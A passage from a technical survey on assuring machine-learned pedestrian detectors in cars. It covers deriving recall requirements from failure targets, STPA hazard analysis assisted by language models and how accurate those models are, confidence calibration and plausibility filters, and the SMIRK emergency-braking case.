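Engineers can also start with an acceptable failure rate and derive the performance a detector needs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a target of at most 10<sup>−3</sup> per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree to allot part of this to the learned sign detector. After adjusting for the two signs an aircraft passes on an average flight, Pai limits the probability that the detector fails to confirm a sign to 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

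The aircraft's speed, its brakes and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images before it is too late to stop. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so the system fails if there are 7 or more misses. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the requirement is

Σ<sub>*k*=7…12</sub> C(12, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>12−*k*</sup> < 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>

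This holds for *p* up to about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, which is equivalent to a recall (the share of signs found) of at least 90 per cent. Testers need 26,393 independent images to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than 0.012.

The rule for combining images matters as much as the detector. The same target would allow a miss rate of about 17 per cent if 5 detections were enough, but only 8 or 9 per cent if 7 were required. The looser rule would also confirm more signs that aren't there. Pai leaves false detections out of the calculation and accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

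Applying the formula to the invented car shows how far average recall can understate the risk. Suppose the car brakes if the detector finds a pedestrian in at least 6 of 12 frames. At the detector's average miss rate of 5 per cent, the car fails in about one of 2 million encounters. But the miss rate for people partly hidden at dusk is 20 per cent, and at that rate the car fails in 3.9 of 1,000 encounters. If such people make up 4 per cent of encounters, the overall failure probability is 1.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, about 300 times the figure based on the average. If they make up 10 per cent, it is 3.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, nearly twice Pai's target. In both cases, the detector's average recall of 95 per cent would meet the 90 per cent requirement.

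The weak point is again the assumption of independence. Pai concedes that successive images of a runway are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements as long as nobody relies on it to verify them. This is only partly convincing, because a detector with 90 per cent recall could miss the same tenth of all signs in every image, and the system would then fail 500 times as often as the target allows. The recall figure is therefore useful as a development goal, but it can't replace a test of whole approaches. Pai keeps the limit per sign as a separate requirement, and demonstrating it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

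### Rating a weakness by judgement

When these numbers are missing, engineers rate risks by judgement. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) does this for the five insufficiencies that Sämann and colleagues listed. It combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard, because an attacker can exploit some of the same weaknesses that cause accidents.

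The hazard from lack of generalisation is a collision, possibly fatal, after the network fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions. If the network is too slow, the driver has no time to take over. If it reports implausible objects, the driver may still regain control, so Pavlitska and colleagues consider the safety impact relatively low, though they see a higher security risk. In the threat analysis, they rate the risks from lack of robustness and lack of generalisation as high, and those from slow processing as medium or low.

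Pavlitska and colleagues say that their ratings rest on their own judgement, not on incident data or a panel of experts. They also rate weaknesses, whereas ISO 26262 rates hazardous events. A car can be exposed to dusk, but hardly to "lack of generalisation". The makers of the invented car could use such ratings to decide which weaknesses to look for first. Once they have found the dusk slice, they need separate ratings for the severity, exposure and controllability of a missed pedestrian at dusk.

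### What programs do and what engineers do

In the methods described so far, programs do much of the searching and arithmetic, while engineers make most of the connections:

| Link | Programs | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the slice | Label images and search for groups with many misses | Check the labels and confirm the result on new images |
| Frequency on the road | Count conditions in driving data | Choose the conditions and the routes |
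| Hazard | None of the work | Match the misses to vehicle behaviour and rate the risk |
| Path to a crash | Simulate braking and calculate bounds | Describe the situation and choose the assumptions |
| Requirement | Solve for the tolerable miss rate | Set the target and justify the formula |
| Fault tree | List the cut sets | Draw the tree and place the slice in it |

Machine learning helps find slices and recognise conditions such as dusk. The other links depend on ordinary calculation or judgement, although language models can now draft hazard entries and fault trees for engineers to check. In 2020, Smith and colleagues planned to build their analysis into AdvoCATE, a tool for writing safety cases. The tool would guide users through choosing and filling in argument templates but leave the decisions to them.

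### Keeping the links up to date

If retraining the detector cuts its miss rate for people partly hidden at dusk from 20 to 8 per cent, every document that contains the old figure is out of date. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system, outlines the SOTIF process as a loop in which engineers who find too much risk modify the function and update the requirements. Someone still has to know which requirements, tests and claims a modification affects.

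ISCaP limits the work needed after retraining by keeping facts about the detector separate from facts about the road. The structure of the argument and the test sets can stay the same. Engineers measure the new miss rates, and a program can recalculate all the bounds that depend on them. The same separation would make sense for the driving data in CUBICS, because retraining makes the old detector's hits and misses at dusk out of date but doesn't affect counts of how often dusk occurs.

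Recent work extends this to the whole safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for systems that keep changing. The template compares each version with the previous one and requires timestamped evidence with automated links to earlier versions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that should trigger an impact analysis, including fine-tuning, a replaced sensor and a newly discovered hazard. It also warns against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark score has improved. Both papers describe what a tool should do, but neither provides one that a carmaker could install.

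Some of the tools for making these connections already exist. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work that connects certification to MLOps pipelines, the software that trains, tests and releases models. When monitoring detects a change in operating conditions, it can trigger an update of the evidence and a new safety evaluation. The review says that in SMIRK, experts still examine the automatic monitor's reports. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for linking every safety claim to its evidence and underlying assumptions, so that new data can strengthen or invalidate the claim. It treats the rules for doing this as an open research problem.

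Automatic recalculation includes only the conditions already in the argument. Retraining might fix the problem at dusk but make the detector worse at finding people with pushchairs. If no claim, requirement or branch of the fault tree covers pushchairs, a program can update every number correctly and still miss the new weakness. The makers therefore have to repeat the search for weak slices after each retraining, and an engineer has to connect whatever it finds to the hazards.

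## Language models as assistants in hazard analysis

A slice search can reveal problems with pushchairs only if the test images include pushchairs. A language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can suggest without any images that pushchairs might cause problems. Suppose the makers of the invented car give a language model a two-page description of the car and ask what could go wrong. The model's list includes people with pushchairs, wet roads that reflect headlights, and drivers who stop paying attention because the car brakes for them.

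This is ML-for-safety, but unlike slice discovery, which uses test results, the language model works from a description. Its list contains no miss rates, and each entry is a hypothesis that somebody has to check. This detector may have no trouble with pushchairs, for example.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses descriptions from language models to identify circumstances that might expose a gap in an autonomous system, then checks them by running them as scenarios in a simulator. A scenario counts as a triggering condition only if the system violates a safety constraint during the run. The scenario and its measured result then serve as evidence in a safety argument that follows ISO/PAS 8800. The scenarios consist of discrete symbols and coordinates rather than detailed images, so a run could show what happens when a van hides a pedestrian, but probably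 not whether a camera would detect a dark coat against a hedge.

### The four steps of STPA

Many of these tools follow system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen although no part is broken. It therefore suits a detector that works as designed but misses people at dusk. For the invented car, the steps might go like this:

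1. The analysts list losses, such as the death of a pedestrian, and hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. One hazard is that the car is heading for a person and is too close to stop. Each hazard, turned round, gives a constraint: the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a person.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and on the basis of which feedback. The braking software controls the brakes and gets its feedback from the detector. The driver also controls the brakes and watches the road.
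3. They look for unsafe control actions by going through four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The software might not brake for a person, brake for a shadow with traffic close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon because the detector loses the person for a few frames.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about. For example, the software doesn't brake because the detector gave a woman in a dark coat a score of 0.3, and the software treats a street without boxes as an empty street.

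Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, because the third and fourth steps of STPA each multiply the number by four. Working through these is tedious for people, and it's the part of the analysis that researchers most often give to a language model.

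### A recommender of walking trails

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, want developers without safety training to be able to do hazard analysis. They analysed a chatbot that uses a language model and data from a trail website to recommend walking trails, such as dog-friendly ones near a certain town. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to help with the analysis.

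They widened the first step of STPA to include harms such as unfair treatment, and people whom the product affects only indirectly, such as local businesses. GPT-4o suggested who these people were, what they valued and what they could lose. The result was 20 groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. A person reading one hazard a minute would need more than 19 hours to read them all, so the model also merged similar hazards, reducing the list to 50, while a person supervised how finely to distinguish them.

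The existing chatbot had few safeguards to analyse, so Hong and colleagues used the second step to design new ones. They picked three hazards, and GPT-4o proposed 10 to 15 measures for each. The researchers weighed the costs and risks, then adopted, changed or combined some proposals. One measure was a dashboard for monitoring the system.

For the last two steps, the researchers examined what happens when data scientists replace the chatbot's language model or change its instructions. GPT-4o worked through a checklist of whether the action could be absent, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. One unsafe control action was an upgrade without thorough analysis, and the matching loss scenario was that the data scientists trust the new version and don't check how it works with the trail data. When the researchers reviewed the results, they found their monitoring plan naive,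 because nothing ensured that anyone would look at the dashboard. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alerts, and a person who checks with the operator every month.

The model therefore supplies lists, and people decide which groups to study, how far to merge the hazards, which hazards to pursue, which measures to build and whether to revise them. Much depends on these decisions. For example, one of the 50 merged hazards is that the chatbot "recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". Hong and colleagues say they wouldn't have thought of this without the analysis. But the entry combines damage to a nature reserve with danger to a walker, which need different remedies. It also wasn't among the three hazards they pursued, which were about personal recommendations, monitoring and the right to withdraw consent. The work is a position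 paper and reports no error rate, so it's unclear how many of the 1,159 hazards were sound.

### How many suggestions are right

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a conventional system, an aircraft's wheel brakes. They gave it a diagram of the brakes and lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 78 per cent of the unsafe control actions and 98 per cent of the loss scenarios as correct and useful. The researchers report that two earlier evaluations found about half or less of the output they examined to be correct.

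The 98 per cent figure looks too high. The lists in the prompt included hazards of unrelated systems, taken from examples in the standard STPA handbook, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios referred to such hazards. In one scenario for the wheel brakes, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The raters accepted all 22. If none of them counted as useful, the share would be 54 per cent.

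The same software helps engineers keep an analysis consistent. It stores each loss, hazard and unsafe control action as a linked object in program code, so an engineer can trace a requirement back to the loss it prevents. GPT-4o can suggest missing links. In a test on 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook, it found every link the handbook lists and, according to the published rates, added nine more. At least one of the extra links was right, since unnecessary exposure to radiation can injure a bystander. Wrong links are also less of a problem than missing ones, because an engineer can delete a wrong link more easily than notice a missing one.

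But the perfect score for finding links means little where almost every pair really is linked. The figures for a military aircraft imply that GPT-4o linked all 21 pairs, 19 of them correctly, so a program that always answered yes would have scored the same. The handbook is public, so the model may also have seen the answers in training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge.

The choice of model makes a large difference too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), which also applies STPA to the language-model tool itself, describes a program for the third step that creates a slot for each of the four ways every control action can be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The paper tests five models on three conventional systems: an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o produced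 an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183.

This fourfold difference is possible because the model also draws up the control structure. A model that lists 12 control actions gets 48 slots, and one that lists 46 gets 184, so a model can complete the third step using an incomplete control structure from the second. Repeated runs of the same model with different random seeds varied much less. Tetteh and colleagues found that the number of unsafe control actions varied by 12 per cent or less in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system. However, runs with similar numbers may still have identified different hazards.

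### Rating the risk

Under ISO 26262, engineers also have to rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial car projects and used 1,000 of them to test nine language models on both describing and rating hazards. All the cases concern one conventional malfunction, unrequested drive force. The evidence is therefore indirect for ML components, although failing to detect a pedestrian would have to be rated in the same three ways.

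For the first task, the models received a scenario, with details such as the road layout, weather and speeds, and described the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Another language model scored these descriptions against the experts' versions, and Wu and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. In a sample of 180 outputs, the scoring model's scores correlated strongly with those of certified safety engineers. The models being tested were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for the chain of events and its fit to the scenario.

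Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible hazard descriptions, but given that score, "plausible" shouldn't be taken to mean accurate. The models often left out bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility, all of which affect the risk. Part of the gap may come from the benchmark, though. In one published example, the experts' version mentions a downhill road and the model's doesn't, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope either.

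In the second task, the models rated severity, exposure and controllability, and a fixed table turned the ratings into an integrity level. Wu and colleagues scored the levels with macro-F1, which measures accuracy separately for each level and averages the results, so rare levels count as much as common ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1. A few hand-written rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171, which was higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90 per cent of the ratings before they settled their differences, so the task isn't just a matter of opinion.

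Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them more likely to rate a case QM, which is below level A, when experts had placed it in levels A to C. This dangerous error rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent of the cases in those levels. The models also overrated some cases. In one, a car is slowing down at a junction at 40 km/h, and a vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts considered this easy to control, which gives level B. The model chose the worst controllability rating, and that mistake alone raised the result to level D.

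*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), which covers six consumer products, reached a similar result. According to *The Competence Shadow*, it found that the models were adequate at imagining hazards but had difficulty with risk assessment that depends on numbers. On this evidence, the makers of the invented car could let a language model propose hazards, but should have engineers rate them.

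### Reasons why a safety argument might fail

Language models can also look for weaknesses in a finished safety case. A **defeater** is a reason to doubt one of its claims. Suppose the car's safety case uses 400 test images to support the claim that the detector finds people at dusk. A defeater might be that all 400 come from the same three evenings. An early trial, *CoDefeater* (2024), used GPT-3.5 to find defeaters in two real safety cases and described its results as preliminary.

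Defeaters are easy to generate, so the problem is telling good ones from poor ones. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier project. Ninety-seven concern a conventional system that protects the particle accelerator at CERN. The other 75 concern an adaptive cruise control that includes machine learning, judging by one defeater, which objects that nobody has analysed how its "black box" of radar sensing and machine learning works.

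Two reviewers gave each defeater separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for identifying a flaw, locating it in the argument and explaining why it mattered. The black-box defeater got 1 for describing the flaw vaguely, 0 for location because it didn't name a specific claim, and 2 for a reasonable explanation. Most explanations scored well, but the reviewers didn't agree on which ones deserved high scores. For the cruise control, one reviewer gave 2 points to 55 of the 75 explanations and the other to 50. They gave the same score in 42 cases, and chance alone would produce about 43.

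Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the grading and report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. This figure seems to count a grade as correct if it matches either reviewer's. The test set consisted mainly of defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed. When they disagreed about a flaw or an explanation in this set, one had given 1 point and the other 2, so either grade would count as correct. The same program scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately. It also gave 2 points in 169 of 184 cases, so its grades would hardly help an engineer decide which defeaters to read first.

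Rohlinger and colleagues attribute a further objection to Graydon (2025), that what researchers call defeaters are often hazards or failure conditions rather than flaws in the reasoning. An example is GPT-4's point that CERN relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect stray particles. The point is worth raising, but it belongs in the hazard analysis, which a general search for defeaters can't replace.

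### When engineers start from a draft

The best-supported argument for using language models is that they have identified hazards and links that people had overlooked, though even a long list can have gaps. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake, the same function as in the invented car. The abstract mentions no learned component, so this evidence is also best treated as indirect. The study found that ChatGPT was too unreliable without human intervention. It might outperform human experts if people designed the process carefully, but its results tended to be less comprehensive.

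Studies of conventional systems give some idea of the errors language models make in hazard analysis. In *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, a language model trained to extract losses and hazards from aviation documents missed about 19 per cent of them, and about 20 per cent of what it extracted was wrong. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA on their own, and neither followed up on its earlier answers, although each step of STPA builds on the one before. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found only 19 to 37 per cent of the generated scenarios valid.

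Whether such a draft saves time depends on how long it takes to check. Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* points out that expert workshops and repeated reviews can delay a project, and Clegg, Habli and McDermid ask in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* whether "fast but flawed" analysis could still be useful. It probably can for lists of hazards, since an engineer can delete an irrelevant entry, such as a satellite in the analysis of a brake, in seconds. A draft controllability rating probably saves little time, because checking one properly takes about as long as making one.

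The argument that language models widen access to hazard analysis is weaker than it first appears, because a team without an expert is the least likely to notice that a hazard has the wrong rating or that the control structure lacks a controller. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), someone who already works in system safety can learn STPA in a few weeks, but most software teams lack that background. Hong and colleagues hope that language models will guide these teams and let the few experts cover more projects, but they also warn of superficial analyses.

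Experts can be misled too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that a system hadn't flagged and acted on its wrong advice. *The Competence Shadow* also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

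*The Competence Shadow* calculates what this could do to a hazard analysis. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 of 100 hazards, and a language model finds 65. If the draft didn't influence her, she would find 85 per cent of the 35 hazards it lacks, for a total of about 95. The paper assumes instead that the draft narrows what she thinks of (a factor of 0.8), that checking it leaves only 30 per cent of her effort for new ideas (0.3), that she drops some findings because the model didn't have them (0.7), and that managers shorten the schedule (0.6). Her chance of finding a hazard that the draft lacks is then

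0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086

so she adds only 3 hazards, and the total of 68 is lower than if she had worked alone. By the same formula, the draft would have to contain about 84 of the 100 hazards to do no harm (the paper gives 74). If she instead makes her own list first and then asks the model what is missing, the paper's estimate is 90.

None of these factors comes from measurements of safety engineers. The 0.3 is probably too low, because people tend to find the most obvious hazards early, so a 70 per cent cut in effort should lose less than 70 per cent of the findings. The claim that writing one's own list first helps is more credible than the estimate of how much it helps, and the precaution takes little effort.

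The makers of the invented car can also test some of the model's suggestions. They can label the people with pushchairs in their test images and count how many the detector misses. To test whether drivers stop paying attention, they would need to observe people in the car, because street images cannot confirm or rule out that hazard.

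## Making the component safer by calibration and filtering

If the makers of the invented car find that their detector often misses people with pushchairs, they can retrain it. They can also leave the network unchanged and calibrate its confidence scores or filter its detections. Both approaches are examples of safety-of-ML.

### How far the scores are from the truth

A detector is well calibrated if a score of 0.8 means that a box contains a pedestrian 80 per cent of the time. The usual measure of the gap is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). Testers sort the boxes into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of boxes that are correct, and average the differences:

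ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (*n*<sub>*m*</sub>/*N*) × |correct<sub>*m*</sub> − score<sub>*m*</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>*m*</sub> is the number of boxes in bin *m* and *N* is the number of boxes in total. Suppose the makers have 1,000 labelled boxes in three bins:

| Boxes | Average score | Share with a pedestrian | Score after temperature scaling (*T* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| 300 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
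| 200 | 20% | 33% | 33% |

The ECE is 0.5 × 13 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 13, or about 12 percentage points. The scores are too extreme at both ends.

**Temperature scaling** corrects this pattern with a single number. The last step of the network computes a value *z*, which can be any number, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 3 gives 95 per cent. Temperature scaling first divides *z* by a constant *T*, the temperature, so with *T* = 2 the 3 becomes 1.5 and the score falls to 82 per cent. Temperatures above 1 move every score towards 50 per cent, and those below 1 move scores away from it. In the example, a temperature of 2 reduces the ECE to about zero.

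The makers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled boxes from images not used in training. This loss is −ln *p* for a box that contains a pedestrian and −ln(1 − *p*) for one that doesn't, where *p* is the score, so confident mistakes produce large losses. A score of 95 per cent gives a loss of 0.05 if the box contains a pedestrian and 3.05 if it doesn't, while a score of 82 per cent gives 0.20 or 1.70. Since 82 per cent of the boxes in the top bin contain a pedestrian, scaling lowers their average loss from 0.59 to 0.47.

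### Deriving a braking threshold from costs

The invented car ignores boxes that score below 0.5, and so far nobody has justified that number. With calibrated scores, the makers can derive a threshold from what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose a miss is *λ* times as bad as a false alarm. If a box contains a pedestrian with probability *p*, ignoring it costs *λp* on average and braking for it costs 1 − *p*. Braking is the better choice if

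*p* ≥ 1/(1 + *λ*)

With a threshold of 0.5, a miss and a false alarm therefore count as equally bad. If the makers consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and the car would brake for the woman in the dark coat, whose box scored 0.3.

The rule fails if the scores are not calibrated. For the detector in the table, a true probability of 10 per cent corresponds to an uncorrected score of 1.2 per cent. If the makers applied the threshold of 0.1 to the uncorrected scores, the car would ignore every box that scored between 1.2 and 10 per cent, although the probability of a pedestrian in such a box is between 10 and 25 per cent. A threshold of 0.012 on the uncorrected scores would give the same decisions as a threshold of 0.1 on the calibrated ones, and the makers could use calibration to work out that number.

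The makers also have to weigh errors by their effect on the car's decisions. The car processes 20 images a second, but a driver experiences a single sudden stop rather than each wrong box. The makers therefore have to estimate how often wrong boxes lead to a stop, which depends on the filters between the detector and the brakes.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose this rule for detectors in bad weather, with a user-chosen *λ*. They also calculate the *λ* that some common practices imply. Developers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of boxes that are correct. In their data, that choice is equivalent to a *λ* of about 1.8, which few safety engineers would knowingly accept because it treats one missed road user as less serious than two false alarms.

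Their experiments so far mostly concern an alternative that limits the share of misses and accepts however many false alarms result. It uses conformal risk control, which picks the highest threshold that keeps the share of misses on labelled images within the limit, less a small allowance for sample size. With 100 images and a limit of 20 per cent, for example, the measured share may be at most 19.2 per cent. The limit then holds on average for new images if they come from the same conditions as the labelled ones.

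In BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Thresholds set on night images brought the miss rate back to 20 per cent or less, but they produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, which would make them useless for emergency braking. Taylor and colleagues instead want users to decide in advance how many false detections to accept. They have not yet fully evaluated their rule. In early results for fog, boxes to which their method gave a probability of about 9 per cent contained a real object 17 per cent of the time, so the rule would discard some boxes that it should keep.

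### Why rescaling can't find a missed pedestrian

Dividing every *z* by the same positive number leaves the boxes in the same order. Suppose the woman's box scores 0.30 and a box around the shadow of a litter bin scores 0.35. With *T* = 2, the scores become 0.40 and 0.42. Whatever the temperature, a threshold low enough to keep the woman's box also keeps the shadow's. To keep only the woman's, the makers need a better network or information that the score doesn't contain, such as a radar signal.

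Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5 either, because *z* keeps its sign. If the makers leave the car's threshold at 0.5, the correction won't change any braking decisions. The second team's correction raised scores from 0.4 to 0.6, so it must have used another method. **Platt scaling** could do this, since it multiplies *z* by one fitted number and adds another. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. But Platt scaling with a positive multiplier also keeps the scores in order. Isotonic regression can make two scores equal, but it can't reverse their order.

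*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on this. It calibrates a camera detector and a lidar detector and also reports mean average precision, which depends on the order of the boxes. Temperature scaling changed the mean average precision from 38.25 to 38.26 for the camera detector and left it at 54.53 for the lidar detector.

A correction that uses more than the score can change the order in which boxes are ranked. Taylor and colleagues train a set of small decision trees on 68 properties of each box, including its size, its position, its overlap with other boxes and some of the network's internal values. Two boxes with the same score can then get different probabilities. This is closer to adding a small second classifier than to rescaling, and it needs much more data. They used 21,831 labelled images. The method can only assess boxes that the network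 produces. In their tests, 11 to 18 per cent of objects had no matching box even when they kept every box that scored at least 0.001.

### Calibration in changed conditions

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested how well calibration holds when conditions change. They fitted the corrections on 40 per cent of the validation data from nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. They tested the corrections on the remaining 60 per cent and on data with ten kinds of artificial sensor disturbance, each at three strengths. In a separate experiment, they trained and calibrated the camera detector on data from Boston and tested it on data from Singapore. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over object classes.

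| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, disturbed | Lidar, normal | Lidar, disturbed | Camera, new city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 10.1 |
| One temperature | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 | not reported |
| One temperature per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| The same, with a measure of familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

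A single temperature hardly helped the camera detector, even on normal data. Separate corrections for cars, pedestrians and other classes worked much better, presumably because the detector is more overconfident about some classes than others. The makers of the invented car have only one class, but by the same reasoning they might benefit from separate corrections for daylight and dusk, if the car can tell which applies.

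Every correction did worse on disturbed data. The error of isotonic regression more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar. In Beemelmanns and colleagues' figures, ordinary corrections perform about as badly as no correction only for the camera, and only when all classes share one correction, although they make the claim without these limits. Isotonic regression fitted separately to each class still cut the camera's error on disturbed data from 13.0 to 7.4 points.

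The paper's own method, in the last row, estimates how closely a detection's internal features resemble those of correct detections in the training data, and uses this estimate in the correction. The gain is small for disturbed sensors and larger for the new city, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

Results from satellite images are less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), fitting a temperature on clear images barely changed the ECE on cloudy ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. The fit included no cloudy images, so the temperature contained no information about them. If the makers of the invented car fit a temperature mostly on daylight images, they should expect similarly little improvement in calibration at dusk.

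### A low calibration error with many misses

The calibration error can also stay low while a detector gets much worse. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The smallest, YOLOv8n, had an ECE of 0.016 on clear days and 0.014 at night, but it found 45 per cent of the people on clear days and only 25 per cent at night.

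Both results can be true because the ECE averages over predicted boxes, so it leaves out people the detector missed. YOLOv8n's detections of people were correct slightly more often at night (73 per cent) than by day (69 per cent). According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues had already criticised the usual measures for neglecting misses. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) similarly points out that a test that counts only correct and false detections leaves out the network's predictions of background.

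The choice of boxes can also distort the ECE. Suppose 100 boxes score 0.9 but only 60 of them contain a pedestrian, a serious error of 30 points. If the testers also count 900 boxes that score 0.01, of which 9 contain a pedestrian, the ECE falls to 3 points. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the grouping into bins matters too. A calibration error therefore means little unless the makers also state which boxes they counted and how many pedestrians the detector missed.

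### Checking detections against common sense

Filtering can use a plausibility check, which compares each detection with a rule that an engineer can write down. For example, the invented car can use the point where the bottom of the detection box meets the road to estimate how far away a person is. If its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 57 pixels high at 30 metres. A box 200 pixels high at that distance would mean a person 6 metres tall, so the software can discard it.

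Such rules are easy to inspect and apply equally to images unlike any in the training data, but they depend on assumptions of their own. For example, the distance estimate assumes a flat road, so on a hill the software could misjudge how far away a person is and reject her as too tall. A check that only rejects detections also cannot recover a missed pedestrian. At best it removes false alarms without adding misses, and the makers have to measure whether it does.

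A rule about persistence can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the detector reports a person at an empty spot in 2 per cent of images and finds a real person in 90 per cent. The makers now require a detection in at least two of three successive images. If the errors are independent and *p* is the chance of a detection in one image, the chance of passing the filter is

3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>

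False detections fall from 2 to 0.12 per cent, and true detections rise from 90 to 97 per cent. No threshold on a single image could achieve both. The improvement comes from the extra images, so it disappears if they contain nothing new:

| Chance of detection in one image | Two of three, independent errors | Two of three, fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (empty spot) | 0.12% | 2% |
| 40% (a person who is hard to see) | 35% | 40% |
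| 80% (a person partly hidden at dusk) | 90% | 80% |
| 90% (an average person) | 97% | 90% |

False detections, like misses, tend to persist from one image to the next, so the true figures lie between those in the last two columns. The second row also shows that if the detector finds a person in fewer than half of the images, the filter makes the car less likely to brake for them.

Waiting also uses up distance. The two-of-three rule needs at least one more image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres in that time. A rule of five detections in ten images would need at least four more, or 2.8 metres. That is a lot for the car in the accident at dusk, which had 9 metres left and needed 12.

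### Rejecting what looks unfamiliar

Developers can train a second model to recognise detections unlike the training data, because nobody can write a rule for every object that a network might mistake for a person. This filter is a kind of learned runtime monitor. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* documents such a filter in unusual detail, because the developers published the system, its test data and its safety case.

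SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately simple: a rural road in clear daylight, speeds of up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, with no other traffic. It decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would hit one in less than four seconds, the software passes the current camera image to the pedestrian detector, a small YOLOv5 network.
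2. If the detector reports a pedestrian with a score of at least 0.448, a second network checks whether the detection looks familiar.
3. A set of rules checks whether it is physically plausible. One of them is that pedestrians don't fly.
4. If the detection passes, the car brakes with full force.

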